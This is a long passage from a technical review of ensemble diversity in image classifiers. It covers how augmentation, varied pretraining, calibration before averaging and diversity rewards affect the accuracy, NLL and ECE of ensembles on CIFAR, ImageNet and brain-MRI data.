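| Class-adjusted mixup | 97.0% | 1.9% | 4.4% | 83.7% | 5.2% | 8.6% |
| AugMix | 97.4% | 0.6% | 3.3% | 84.2% | 5.1% | 6.7% |

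Mixup's blended labels lower confidence, and so does averaging the networks' predictions, as Rahaman and Thiery also found, mostly with small training sets. Wen and colleagues add that label smoothing also harms an ensemble's calibration, especially when it moves 20% or more of each label to other classes. On corrupted images the networks are overconfident, so the lower confidence helps, and mixup improves the ECE.

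The two papers are compatible because they study different changes. Stickland and Murray used augmentation methods that don't change the label. A rotated cat is still labeled entirely as a cat, so the augmentation doesn't train the network to be less confident. They also compared varying the severity across members with keeping it uniform, whereas Wen and colleagues compared ensembles with and without an augmentation. The AugMix row supports this explanation on CIFAR-10, where AugMix improved both accuracy and ECE.

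On CIFAR-100, however, AugMix raised the deep ensemble's ECE from 2.1% to 5.1%, although it barely changed a BatchEnsemble's (2.8% to 3.0%). Keeping the labels intact therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration. Wen and colleagues describe AugMix with an extra loss term that rewards a network for making similar predictions for different distortions of one image, but Stickland and Murray left that term out. Neither paper tests whether this omission explains the higher ECE.

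Wen and colleagues propose class-adjusted mixup as a fix. After each pass through the training data, the method compares confidence with accuracy for each class on validation images, then applies mixup only to classes on which the network is overconfident. On CIFAR-10, it applied mixup to cats and dogs in over 80% of the passes but to cars and ships in under 10%. For a BatchEnsemble, it cut the ECE from 6.4% to 1.2% with almost no loss of accuracy. For a deep ensemble, the ECE remained higher than when training without mixup.

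### Members that ignore or track rotation

Pretraining is a more deliberate way to make members differ. In *Multi-Symmetry Ensembles*, Loh, Han and colleagues (2023) pretrained some networks to be invariant to rotation and others to be equivariant to it. An invariant network gives an image and its rotated copy the same features, while an equivariant network gives them features that differ predictably. Equivariance should help with dogs, which are nearly always upright in photographs, and invariance should help with flowers, which look much the same when rotated.

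Both kinds begin with contrastive pretraining, which needs no class labels. It makes two altered copies of every image in a batch and trains the network to match them up. If $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the features of two copies of the same image, scaled to length 1, the loss for copy $i$ is

$$-\ln \frac{e^{z_i \cdot z_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k \ne i} e^{z_i \cdot z_k/\tau}}$$

where the sum covers the other copies in the batch and $\tau$ is a fixed constant. This is the log loss for picking out the right partner. For an invariant network, the alterations include rotations by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, so the network has to match copies regardless of their angle. For an equivariant network, they don't include rotation. Instead, the researchers rotate the image separately and add a second loss, with a weight of 0.4, for predicting the angle from the features.

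Loh and colleagues then trained every network to classify ImageNet with the usual labels and averaged the members' probabilities. All the networks were 50-layer ResNets. Equivariant networks were 76.9% accurate and invariant ones 76.0%. The next table compares ensembles built by repeatedly adding the network that most improved the score on validation images.

| | 2 members | 3 members | 4 members | 5 members |
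|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, invariant only | 77.65% | 78.24% | 78.59% | 78.75% |
| Accuracy, equivariant only | 78.32% | 78.87% | 79.09% | 79.17% |
| Accuracy, both kinds | 78.32% | 78.94% | 79.28% | 79.43% |
| NLL, invariant only | 0.877 | 0.849 | 0.835 | 0.826 |
| NLL, equivariant only | 0.840 | 0.818 | 0.806 | 0.799 |
| NLL, both kinds | 0.843 | 0.816 | 0.803 | 0.797 |

The mixed ensemble had a slightly worse NLL than the equivariant one with two members, but a slightly better NLL with three or more. This fits the theory that diversity grows with the size of the ensemble. With five members, the advantage was only 0.002 in NLL and about a quarter of a percentage point in accuracy. Randomly chosen members gave a similar advantage in accuracy (79.3% against 79.1%), so the selection procedure doesn't explain the advantage.

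With three or more members, the mixed ensemble was also slightly more accurate on the images left after Loh and colleagues removed those with its least confident predictions. Their main results don't include ECE, so they don't measure calibration directly.

The weaker, invariant networks may have helped because they were still better than the equivariant ones on 36.3% of the ImageNet classes, while the equivariant networks were better on 47.7%. With three members, exactly one network in a pair was right on 17.5% of images in the mixed ensemble, 17.0% in the invariant one and 15.6% in the equivariant one. Most of the mixed ensemble's extra disagreement compared with the equivariant one is therefore also present among invariant networks alone, probably because less accurate networks make more mistakes on which to disagree.

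On other datasets, the benefit of mixing the two kinds depended on how close each came to being the better one on half the classes. On a version of ImageNet made up of drawings and other renditions, equivariant networks were better on 76.5% of classes, and adding invariant networks helped little or not at all. On iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, a mixed pair was 59.9% accurate, against 58.4% for an equivariant pair. But single invariant networks are more accurate than equivariant ones there (56.3% against 55.1%), and the comparison lacks an invariant pair, so some of the gain comes from the invariant network's higher accuracy rather than from diversity.

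### Eighty-two networks compared by their mistakes

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared many more ways of training. They paired each of 82 ImageNet classifiers with a standard 50-layer ResNet of about 76.5% accuracy. For each pair they measured the error inconsistency, the share of test images that exactly one of the two networks gets right. In the main comparison, every network was between 74% and 78% accurate, so a gain could not come simply from adding a much more accurate network.

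| Partner | Main difference from the standard network | Partner's accuracy | Error inconsistency | Pair's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Random starting weights | 76.2% | 8.5% | 77.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Label smoothing of 0.1 | 76.2% | 8.8% | 77.3% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Architecture | 76.9% | 11.4% | 78.7% |
| SimCLR | Contrastive pretraining on the same images | 75.6% | 12.8% | 78.4% |
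| ViT-S/16 | Architecture and a larger labelled dataset | 77.9% | 12.5% | 79.7% |
| CLIP-S | Pretraining task and data | 75.7% | 16.9% | 80.4% |
| CLIP-L, zero-shot | Pretraining task and data, no ImageNet labels | 76.6% | 21.4% | 83.2% |
| ALIGN, zero-shot | Pretraining task and data, no ImageNet labels | 75.5% | 23.0% | 83.4% |

CLIP and ALIGN learn by matching pictures to text. A zero-shot version is not trained on ImageNet's labels. It chooses the class whose description, such as "photo of an apple", best fits the picture. ALIGN and the standard network had accuracies of 75.5% and 76.5% alone, and 83.4% when paired. Pairing the standard network with a second one that had different starting weights raised accuracy by only about a point.

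When the networks disagreed more, averaging had more mistakes to fix and fixed a larger share of them. With ALIGN, the figures imply that both networks were right on about 64.5% of images. Only one was right on another 23%, and the average must have been right on roughly 19 of those 23 points, or about 82%. For two standard networks, the share is a little over 60%. Both estimates ignore the few images where averaging turns two wrong answers into a right one. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues explain the difference by specialisation. In a similar pair, CLIP was more confident on man-made objects and the standard network on nature, so the correct network outweighed the wrong one more often.

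ALIGN and the CLIP models differ from the standard network in both training objective and data, so their results can't be credited to the objective alone. SimCLR used a different pretraining objective on the same images, and its error inconsistency was only 12.8%. ViT-S/16, which used ordinary labels but a different dataset and architecture, had about the same error inconsistency. Label smoothing had almost no effect, which agrees with the small differences Kornblith and colleagues found between losses.

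Two weaker networks in the appendix make it even harder to tell why some networks' errors differ so much. A small zero-shot CLIP model was 63.3% accurate and had an error inconsistency of 26.8%. BiT-JFT, which learned from ordinary labels on a different, very large image collection, was 65.6% accurate and had an error inconsistency of 27.4%, so learning to match text to pictures evidently isn't necessary for such large differences. Neither these two networks nor the two most useful partners in the table trained on ImageNet's labels. Training on the same labels may make networks' errors more alike whatever they learned before, but the study doesn't isolate that effect.

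Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues first applied temperature scaling to all 82 networks because they found it necessary for the best ensemble performance. The fitted temperatures ranged from 0.01 for the small zero-shot CLIP model to 1.7 for one vision transformer, so unscaled networks would have had very unequal influence. The paper also describes averaging logits rather than probabilities, so the scale of each network's scores directly affects the average.

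The paper reports accuracy for the ensembles, not NLL or ECE. The limit that Wu and Gales proved suggests that if the standard network and ALIGN were each calibrated, averaging their probabilities would give a mean confidence of at most about 76%. At 83.4% accuracy, the ensemble would be underconfident by at least 7 points until someone recalibrated it.

### When a weaker partner helps a stronger network

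A much weaker model can still improve an ensemble if it is different enough. Averaging the small zero-shot CLIP model with the standard network gave about 78% accuracy, slightly more than averaging two standard networks, although CLIP alone was 13 points less accurate than the standard network. In a larger test, Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues started from BiT-1k, which is 82.9% accurate, and added only models with at most 77.4% accuracy, choosing each to maximise the ensemble's accuracy. The ensemble reached up to 86.7%. This figure is probably somewhat optimistic if they chose the members using the same images as for the final score.

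The appendix also has cases where a weaker partner did harm. The table below pairs the standard network with each of seven stronger ones. The column for images that only the standard network got right isn't in the paper but follows from its figures. For example, if exactly one network is right on 17.4% of images and the stronger network is 14.0 points more accurate, the weaker one alone is right on (17.4 − 14.0) / 2 = 1.7% of images.

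| Stronger network | Its accuracy | Error inconsistency | Only the standard network right | Pair's accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-1k | 82.9% | 15.9% | 4.6% | 84.3% | +1.4 |
| ALIGN, classifier fitted on ImageNet | 84.7% | 16.8% | 4.2% | 85.5% | +0.8 |
| CLIP-L, classifier fitted on ImageNet | 85.0% | 16.4% | 3.8% | 85.4% | +0.3 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 80.9% | 11.5% | 3.4% | 81.0% | +0.1 |
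| ViT-G/14 | 88.9% | 18.0% | 2.6% | 88.4% | −0.5 |
| ViT-H/14 | 88.3% | 16.5% | 2.2% | 87.5% | −0.8 |
| MPL | 90.2% | 17.4% | 1.7% | 89.0% | −1.3 |

The share of images that only the weaker network gets right correctly ranks all seven pairs by how much averaging helped or hurt. Neither the accuracy gap nor the error inconsistency alone predicts this. EfficientNet-B3 was the closest to the standard network in accuracy, but the pair gained almost nothing because the two made similar mistakes. ViT-G/14 had the highest error inconsistency and still lost accuracy. Seven pairs are too few to establish a rule, and a better weighting might prevent the losses. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a weaker network can only add correct answers that the stronger one lacks, and averaging puts the stronger network's correct answers at risk.

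### A standard network and a robust one

Those comparisons used ordinary ImageNet test images. A weaker member can be more useful if it keeps working when the data change. *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (Kumar, Ma and colleagues, 2022) averaged a standard network with a "robust" one, trained to rely less on clues that hold only in the training data. The robust networks included zero-shot CLIP, networks with different pretraining, and networks with only the last layer trained on the task's labels.

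The method fits a temperature for each network on familiar data, so that its mean confidence matches its accuracy, and then averages the probabilities. Across eleven natural shifts, such as new countries for satellite images, the standard networks averaged 65.2% accuracy on the shifted data, the robust ones 72.3% and the ensembles 74.5%. On familiar data the figures were 88.7%, 86.8% and 90.3%. Combining a standard network with a robust one also did better than combining two standard or two robust networks, so the gain didn't come just from having two members.

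On ImageNet, the robust member was far better on some shifted images but much weaker on familiar ones, with 68.4% accuracy against 81.7%. Adding it still raised accuracy on familiar images slightly, to 82.0%.

Calibrating each network before averaging matters because members with very different training can be overconfident to different degrees. Suppose a standard network gives "cat" 0.98, while a robust one gives "cat" 0.15 and "dog" 0.85. Their average favours cat, at 0.565. If the standard network's 0.98 is overconfident and calibration reduces it to 0.80, the average for cat falls to 0.475 and the ensemble chooses dog. When the networks are equally overconfident, calibrating them first has less to correct. Kumar and colleagues use this difference to explain why their result differs from those of earlier studies of near-identical members, in which calibrating the members didn't help.

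Across fourteen datasets, including three with artificial shifts, calibrating the networks before averaging them raised the ensembles' accuracy on shifted data from 73.1% to 74.7%. Choosing the networks' weights in the average to maximise accuracy on unshifted data gave only 72.1%, because this favours whichever network does well on unshifted data.

Calibrating the members determines how much influence each network has, but the ensemble may still need its own temperature afterwards. The members' ECEs rose from 1.6% and 2.3% on familiar data to 11.3% and 6.8% on shifted data. The main results for the ensembles are accuracies, which don't measure how reliable the combined confidence was.

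Kumar and colleagues also worked out a simplified case in which the two networks' outputs are independent once the true class is known. If both are calibrated and the classes are equally common, the probability of class $y$ given the two predictions is

$$P(y \mid \text{both}) \;\propto\; p^{\text{std}}_y \, p^{\text{rob}}_y$$

so the best combination multiplies the probabilities, or equivalently adds the logits. With two classes, multiplying and averaging choose the same class and differ only in confidence. If both networks give "cat" 0.8, the average is 0.8 but the product rule gives 0.94. Real networks are rarely that independent, and in the experiments averaging probabilities was slightly more reliable under shift than adding logits.

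The same analysis shows that the method fails when a misleading clue reverses, because the ensemble's accuracy then falls between those of the two networks. If the clue only weakens or disappears, the ensemble is at least as accurate as either network. In one dataset, waterbirds appear mostly against water in training but against land in the test. On the worst-affected group of images, the standard network was 60.4% accurate and the robust one 88.1%. Their average was less accurate than the robust network alone, because the reversed background often made the standard network confident and wrong.

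### Six pretrained networks on brain scans

Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, reports one of the few tests of accuracy, NLL and ECE for an average of networks pretrained in different ways. The six networks classify brain MRI scans as one of three types of tumour or no tumour. Some were pretrained on labelled everyday photographs. The others include DINOv2, pretrained on 142 million unlabelled images, and MedSigLIP, pretrained on medical images paired with text. Asare then trained all six on the same scans with the same label-smoothed loss, and gave each its own temperature before averaging their predictions.

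| | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six networks, after scaling | 94.5% to 95.6% | 0.234 to 0.277 | 0.031 to 0.043 |
| Equal average of the six | 95.4% | 0.207 | 0.019 |

The average wasn't significantly more accurate than the most accurate network. Of 1,600 test images, it got 8 right that the network got wrong and 10 wrong that the network got right. But it had a lower NLL than every member and the best ECE of all. Part of the calibration gain probably came from offsetting poor temperature scaling. Label smoothing had left the networks underconfident on the validation images, where they were 98% to 99% accurate, so the fitted temperatures sharpened their predictions. Test accuracy was about three to four points lower, so the sharpened predictions were too confident, and averaging softened them.

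The accuracy result is less surprising because the networks made similar mistakes. All six were wrong on 52 of the images, so even a perfect way of choosing between them would have reached only 96.75%. They were pretrained on different tasks and data, as in the ImageNet comparison, but here Asare then trained all their layers on the same labelled scans. Near-duplicates may also have hidden differences between the networks, since 36% of the test images had one in the training data. Asare trained each network only once, so some of the small differences may be due to chance.

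In a second test, Asare used 1,675 images from another collection, after removing near-duplicates of images in the first. The networks' accuracy ranged from 77.6% to 95.0%. MedSigLIP, which had been the best on the validation images, was the worst on these. An ensemble with weights fitted on the validation images gave MedSigLIP 71% of the weight and fell to 78.3% accuracy. The equal average, which also included MedSigLIP, matched the best network's 95.0% accuracy, but its ECE was higher, at 0.043 against 0.031.

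## Experiments that reward members for disagreeing

Changing the loss, the augmentation or the pretraining task produces disagreement only as a side effect, and it also changes much else. A more direct method is to train all the members together and add a reward for disagreement to their loss. The design, data and labels stay the same, and one number sets the weight of the reward relative to the members' own losses. In large networks, the extra disagreement has mostly done more harm than good. The results are better for small networks, for members that share most of their weights, and for rewards that don't act on the predictions for the training images.

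### A reward inside the loss

The Jensen gap, which is the members' average loss minus the ensemble's loss, is a natural measure to reward. If $\ell_m$ is the loss of member $m$, $\ell_{\text{ens}}$ the loss of the averaged prediction, $J$ the Jensen gap and $\lambda$ the strength of the reward, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \ell_m - \lambda J \;=\; \ell_{\text{ens}} + (1-\lambda)\,J$$

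Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives an ordinary ensemble. Setting $\lambda = 1$ trains the averaged prediction directly, as if the ensemble were one big network. A negative $\lambda$ discourages disagreement.

The right-hand side shows that ordinary training penalises disagreement, because every member has to predict well alone. For example, the two pairs of members compared earlier both give the true class an average of 0.6, but the pair that gave it 0.9 and 0.3 has a higher training loss than the pair that gave it 0.7 and 0.5. A strength between 0 and 1 only reduces this penalty.

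| Strength $\lambda$ | Members at 0.9 and 0.3 | Members at 0.7 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.655 | 0.525 |
| 0.5 | 0.583 | 0.518 |
| 1 | 0.511 | 0.511 |
| 1.5 | 0.439 | 0.504 |

At a strength of 1, the loss depends only on the members' average prediction, so it doesn't stop them from drifting apart. Above 1, it favours whichever of two pairs with the same average disagrees more. Jeffares, Liu and colleagues proved in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023) that the training loss has no lower limit when the strength is above 1. If one of two members is certain of the true class and the other's probability for it falls towards zero, the ensemble's loss never exceeds 0.693, but the gap between the members' average loss and the ensemble's loss grows without limit.

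### Small and large networks

Abe and colleagues trained 574 ensembles on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a smaller relative of ImageNet. Each had four members, or three on ImageNet. The small networks were LeNet and an 8-layer ResNet, and the large ones included an 18-layer ResNet, VGG, Wide ResNet and DenseNet. The researchers rewarded or penalised one of four measures of disagreement:

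- the Jensen gap;
- the variance of the members' probabilities for the true class, divided by the largest of them;
- the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence, between each member's prediction and the average of the others;
- the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the members' average entropy.

The Jensen gap and the variance depend only on the true class, while the other two measures depend on every class. The table counts the rewarded ensembles whose accuracy was higher than, similar to (within two standard errors) or lower than that of ordinary ensembles.

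| Rewarded measure | Small networks: higher / similar / lower | Large networks: higher / similar / lower |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen gap | 17 / 6 / 0 | 3 / 8 / 23 |
| Variance for the true class | 20 / 0 / 0 | 5 / 5 / 25 |
| Each member against the others | 10 / 2 / 11 | 1 / 12 / 18 |
| Entropy difference | 16 / 3 / 1 | 7 / 10 / 17 |

Rewarding members for disagreeing helped 73% of the 86 small-network ensembles. It hurt 61% of the 134 large-network ensembles and made no significant difference to another 29%. The paper's overall counts differ from this breakdown by up to four ensembles. The percentages pool mild and strong rewards, so they don't measure how likely a carefully tuned reward is to help.

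On ImageNet, an ordinary ensemble of three 18-layer networks was 71.49% accurate. Rewarding the Jensen gap lowered this to 71.10% at a reward strength of 0.5 and to 70.16% at 0.9. These runs have no error bars, so the smaller drop could be due to chance.

When Abe and colleagues rewarded disagreement among 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10, NLL, Brier score and ECE got worse along with accuracy, although they plot these three measures without listing the values. Lowering confidence through disagreement can improve ECE when networks are overconfident, as large ones tend to be. But ordinary averaging had probably removed most of the overconfidence already, since Zamyatin and colleagues measured an ECE of only 0.7% for a similar deep ensemble.

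The reward made the members disagree more on test images, as intended. In the large networks, though, the members' average NLL rose by more than the Jensen gap did, so the ensembles did not meet the break-even condition. In the small networks, the gap could rise by more than the average NLL.

An experiment on a table of forest-cover data suggests that rewarding disagreement gradually shifts from helpful to harmful as the networks get larger. The reward improved ensembles of networks with two layers of 32 units and harmed ensembles of networks with eight layers of 1,024 units. With eight layers of 512 units, a moderate reward helped and a stronger one did harm.

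*Discouraging* disagreement with a penalty hurt 56% of 82 small-network ensembles. Of 149 large-network ensembles trained with the penalty, 74% did as well as ordinary ensembles or better. Abe and colleagues suggest that the penalty may reduce variance in much the same way as making the networks larger, but they haven't confirmed this.

### Why confident predictions suffer

They explain the harm by first noting that most of a large network's predictions are confident and correct. On ImageNet, an ensemble of 50-layer networks makes about 55% of its predictions with a confidence above 0.9, and about 95% of those are right. If two members both give the true class 0.99, they can hardly disagree unless at least one of them gets worse. Lowering one to 0.79 raises their average loss by 0.113 but the Jensen gap by only 0.006, so the ensemble's loss rises from 0.010 to 0.117. Two members that both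 give the true class 0.5 can move in opposite directions, and if they move to 0.7 and 0.3, the ensemble's loss stays at 0.693.

A reward that affected only wrong predictions would avoid this problem, but it would have to identify mistakes on new images in advance. To see which predictions the reward affected, Abe and colleagues looked at the test images on which rewarded members disagreed most, and found that an ordinary ensemble had classified most of them correctly. The same was true of small networks and even of random forests. On this account, small networks differ because they make fewer confident, correct predictions that the reward could make worse.

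If confidence is the problem, rewarding disagreement should do less harm to networks whose outputs have no upper limit. Results for ensembles of large networks trained with squared error on the class labels support this, since 12 of 16 improved when the researchers rewarded disagreement. These experiments used CIFAR images and did not test the prediction of quantities such as prices.

The label smoothing test is much weaker support for the explanation, although the paper's main text presents it as support. Smoothing of 0.1 reduced the harm somewhat, but accuracy still fell as the reward grew. This doesn't refute the explanation either, because with ten classes the labelled class still has a target of 0.91, and the networks may have stayed too confident for the test to show much.

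### Disagreement that cancels out

Training the average directly has also failed in small networks, so spoiled confident predictions can't be the whole problem. Jeffares and colleagues compared direct training with training the members separately for eight network designs on ImageNet. Direct training gave lower accuracy in every case, by 4 to 14 points. For five 18-layer networks, accuracy fell from 68.1% to 62.7%. The largest fall, from 56.3% to 42.7%, was for SqueezeNet, a very compact design and the least accurate of the eight. If the harm came only from spoiling confident predictions, SqueezeNet should have lost the least.

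They call their explanation learner collusion. Suppose two members both correctly predict 10. If one shifts to 15 and the other to 5, their average is still right, but the measured diversity rises from 0 to 25. The members haven't learned anything different about the data, and each now depends on the other's error to cancel its own.

Jeffares and colleagues looked for signs of this in networks that predict numbers from tables of data. Diversity rose steeply as the strength approached 1. On a weather dataset it reached about 2.5, while the ensemble's squared error stayed near 0.1. When they removed each member's constant offset from the ensemble's mean prediction, which leaves the averaged predictions unchanged, around half of the diversity at a strength of 1 typically disappeared. Dropping some members at random also raised the error sharply near a strength of 1, but barely at lower strengths.

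The cancellation is less reliable on new data. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the gap between training and test loss was much larger for ensembles trained on their members' average than for those whose members were trained separately. The damage typically appeared only as the strength of the reward neared 1, so Jeffares and colleagues leave open whether a partial reward could be useful.

Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues reported the same failure eight years earlier in *Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015). Training on the averaged probabilities lowered accuracy from 80.7% to 77.1% on CIFAR-10, from 66.5% to 62.8% on CIFAR-100, and from 59.9% to 49.8% for an early ImageNet design. They attributed the drop to numerical instability and to the averaging step, which passes the same correction back to every member.

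Jeffares and colleagues point out that with probability averaging, the corrections do differ at the members' logits. If two members give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, separate losses push that class's logit up by 0.05 and 0.35, respectively. The loss of the average pushes it up by 0.075 and 0.175. The weaker member gets half the correction it would get from ordinary training, which is consistent with the finding that training on the loss of the average produces poor individual members.

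### Members that specialise

Lee and colleagues also tried a far stronger way to make four networks differ. Each training image updates only the $k$ members with the lowest loss on it, so members specialise in what they already do best. Setting $k = 4$ gives an ordinary ensemble, because every member learns from every image. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10.

| $k$ | Accuracy of the members | Accuracy of the average | At least one member right |
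|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% to 27% | 28.4% | 93.1% |
| 2 | 27% to 56% | 75.2% | 92.8% |
| 3 | 41% to 70% | 79.8% | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77% | 80.7% | 89.8% |

With $k = 1$, the members divided the ten classes almost completely between them. At least one of the four was right on 93% of the images, more than in the ordinary ensemble, but their average was right on only 28%. A member that hasn't learned to recognize trucks can still make a confident prediction about a picture of one, and averaging gives that prediction the same weight as the others. With $k = 2$, averaging made up for most, but not all, of the members' weakness. Training on a mixture of this loss and ordinary cross-entropy beat the ordinary ensemble on CIFAR-10 by about one percentage point.

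### Rewarding disagreement on random noise

If the harm comes from spoiling good predictions on real images, one remedy is to reward disagreement somewhere else. Mehrtens, González and Mukhopadhyay (2022), in *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization*, feed the members images of random noise during training and reward them for giving unrelated outputs. For two members, the reward on a noise image is

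$$\ln(1 - c^2)$$

where $c$ is the cosine of the angle between their lists of logits. It is highest when the lists are at right angles and falls without limit as they line up. On the real images, each member still trains with ordinary cross-entropy.

They tested ensembles of five 20-layer networks with three degrees of weight sharing. Members of a deep ensemble share no weights, members of a TreeNet share their early layers, and members of a BatchEnsemble share nearly all their weights. The arrows in the table show the effect of the reward on CIFAR-10. The corrupted images have the most severe of five levels of damage.

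| | Deep ensemble | TreeNet | BatchEnsemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% → 93.3% | 91.9% → 91.6% | 90.5% → 90.4% |
| NLL | 0.210 → 0.217 | 0.286 → 0.305 | 0.455 → 0.343 |
| ECE | 2.3% → 2.2% | 3.5% → 3.0% | 9.7% → 3.7% |
| Accuracy, corrupted | 54.3% → 57.9% | 52.3% → 54.5% | 51.2% → 54.5% |
| NLL, corrupted | 1.783 → 1.494 | 1.990 → 1.822 | 2.254 → 1.649 |
| ECE, corrupted | 17.0% → 13.4% | 23.4% → 21.3% | 28.5% → 17.5% |

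On familiar images, the reward clearly helped only the BatchEnsemble, whose members otherwise barely disagree. The reward cut its ECE by more than half and its NLL by a quarter, with almost no loss of accuracy. On corrupted images, the reward improved accuracy, NLL and ECE for all three kinds of ensemble. A BatchEnsemble of two members trained with the reward was more accurate on these images than one of five trained without it (53.3% against 51.2%).

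The ECEs were measured after temperature scaling, with a separate temperature for each level of corruption, fitted by cross-validation on the test images. These ECEs are optimistic because labelled test images aren't available for fitting a temperature in real use, but the procedure was the same with and without the reward.

Mehrtens and colleagues also tried an older method that rewards members for disagreeing about the *wrong* classes on real training images. It cut the deep ensemble's ECE on corrupted images further, to 12.6%, but raised its NLL on familiar images from 0.210 to 0.241. Rewarding disagreement on real images again did harm that using noise images mostly avoided.

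These gains don't contradict the failures in large networks, because the networks here are small. The 20-layer network has about 0.27 million parameters, while the similarly named 18-layer network that Abe and colleagues counted as large has 11 million. A 44-layer TreeNet, also small by that standard, improved too.

The results were worse on CIFAR-100. The noise reward lowered the deep ensemble's accuracy on familiar images from 72.6% to 70.8% and raised its NLL from 1.008 to 1.070. Even the BatchEnsemble did not benefit there, and its ECE stayed at 7.3%. On corrupted images, accuracy and NLL still improved slightly. Mehrtens and colleagues think five members are too few for a hundred classes, but the reward still slightly raised the NLL on familiar images in a TreeNet with 20 members.

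### Rewarding members for using different features

A reward can also apply to the networks' weights instead of their predictions. Suteu and Şerban (2026), in *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation*, build all members from one shared network. Each member has its own final layers and its own numbers between 0 and 1 that control how strongly it uses each shared feature. Two members can then make the same prediction while weighting the features differently.

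Nothing in the ordinary loss pushes these numbers apart, so the researchers add a penalty. If $s_m$ is how strongly member $m$ uses a feature, the penalty for that feature is

$$\sum_m \ln \frac{e^{s_m/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

The penalty is highest when every member uses the feature equally, so minimising it assigns each feature to only some of the members. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the penalty favours unequal use, and is unrelated to temperature scaling. For two members, changing their use of a feature from equal to 0.9 and 0.1 lowers the penalty by 6.6 when $\tau = 0.1$, but by only 0.16 when $\tau = 1$. A low $\tau$ therefore gives more diverse members.

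On CIFAR-100, varying $\tau$ moved ensembles of three network designs smoothly along a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. The diversity of the weights was strongly correlated with the Jensen gap of the predictions, with absolute correlations of 0.83 to 0.97, so practitioners can monitor diversity without labelled data.

The differences can be small. With four members based on a 50-layer network, $\tau = 0.5$ gave an NLL of 0.708 and an ECE of 2.2%, while the more diverse setting of $\tau = 0.1$ gave 0.701 and 1.6%. Accuracy was 80.8% in both cases.

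The next table compares ensembles at $\tau = 0.1$ with other networks on CIFAR-100. The last column gives results for a single trained network that the researchers converted into an ensemble and trained briefly again. Each cell gives accuracy, NLL and ECE.

| | Single network | Deep ensemble of four | Four members, shared network | Single network, converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.1% / 1.016 / 9.3% | 78.2% / 0.800 / 1.8% | 77.8% / 0.826 / 1.6% | 76.9% / 0.831 / 2.1% |
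| ResNet-50 | 78.3% / 0.905 / 8.9% | 80.9% / 0.713 / 2.6% | 80.8% / 0.701 / 1.6% | 77.5% / 0.788 / 1.9% |
| Wide ResNet-28 | 81.2% / 0.736 / 7.8% | 83.0% / 0.602 / 3.3% | 84.4% / 0.584 / 5.1% | 80.2% / 0.663 / 1.3% |

The shared networks had roughly a quarter of the parameters of deep ensembles and did about as well, though they need as much computation to make a prediction. For ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet-28, conversion lowered accuracy by about a point but clearly improved NLL and ECE. The same happened when BERT, a pretrained language model, classified film reviews as positive or negative. Three members had an accuracy of 91.9% and an NLL of 0.23, compared with 92.6% and 0.27 for the single model.

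None of these comparisons includes a temperature-scaled single network, which might have improved calibration as much without losing accuracy. How much the penalty itself contributes is also uncertain. Changing its overall weight from 0.0001 to 0.1 made almost no difference to accuracy or NLL. Suteu and Şerban take this as evidence that $\tau$ alone determines the solution training reaches, but the test did not include a run without the penalty.

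Suteu and Şerban think their results are compatible with the failures in large networks, because Abe and colleagues rewarded only differences in predictions. Sharing features also limits how weak each member can become. Suteu and Şerban compared their method with Packed Ensembles, which split a network's channels among separate members, so each member gets narrower as more are added. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, going from four to sixteen members lowered the packed ensemble's accuracy from 81.2% to 74.9%, and raised its NLL from 0.710 to 0.949 and its ECE from 1.9% to 11.9%. With shared features and $\tau = 0.5$, the same increase in members raised accuracy from 80.8% to 81.6% and lowered the NLL from 0.708 to 0.675.

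## Comparisons with stronger members, larger networks and recalibrated networks

Most of the experiments so far compare an ensemble with one of its own members or with another ensemble of about the same size. Anyone with the resources for several weak networks could instead average stronger networks, train one larger network, or recalibrate a single good one. An ensemble of weak but diverse networks can easily do better than one weak network and still do worse than these alternatives.

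### Choosing members from a pool

Abe and colleagues, who found that rewarding disagreement mostly harmed ensembles of large networks, also studied diversity that doesn't make the members worse. They gathered 304 trained networks from their own and other projects, 206 for CIFAR-10 and 98 for ImageNet, and combined them into ensembles of four. Each of the 1,477 mixed ensembles contained randomly chosen networks of similar performance. Each of the other 25 contained separately trained copies of one design.

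They plotted each ensemble's NLL against the average NLL of its members. The difference between the two is the Jensen gap. When the members were equally good, ensembles that mixed designs generally had a slightly lower NLL than those with a single design. But the quality of the members mattered far more. The ensembles with the lowest NLL contained the strongest networks, even though strong designs such as a 152-layer ResNet and DenseNet-161 made very similar predictions and weak ones such as AlexNet disagreed a lot. The pattern was the same on corrupted ImageNet images and on CINIC-10, which has CIFAR-10's classes but takes its pictures from ImageNet.

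According to Abe and colleagues, diverse members did no harm, but choosing four diverse, middling networks means giving up the chance to choose four better ones.

The Jensen gap can't exceed the members' average NLL, which explains part of the pattern. Four members with an average NLL of 0.2 can have a gap of at most 0.2. Members with an average of 1.0 could have a gap of 0.5, but their ensemble's NLL would be 0.5, still worse than the stronger members' average. Strong members therefore have to score low on this measure of diversity, so their low score isn't evidence that diversity is useless. It is more informative that none of the weaker groups disagreed enough to make up for their higher average NLL.

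### Why decision trees show the opposite

Abe and colleagues ran the same analysis on random forests that classify handwritten digits, varying tree depth. The best forest was the most diverse, even though its individual trees had a worse NLL than shallower trees.

Shallow trees share a bias that averaging can't remove. Deep trees have less bias but more variance, because each one also fits chance patterns in its own training sample. Averaging removes much of that variance.

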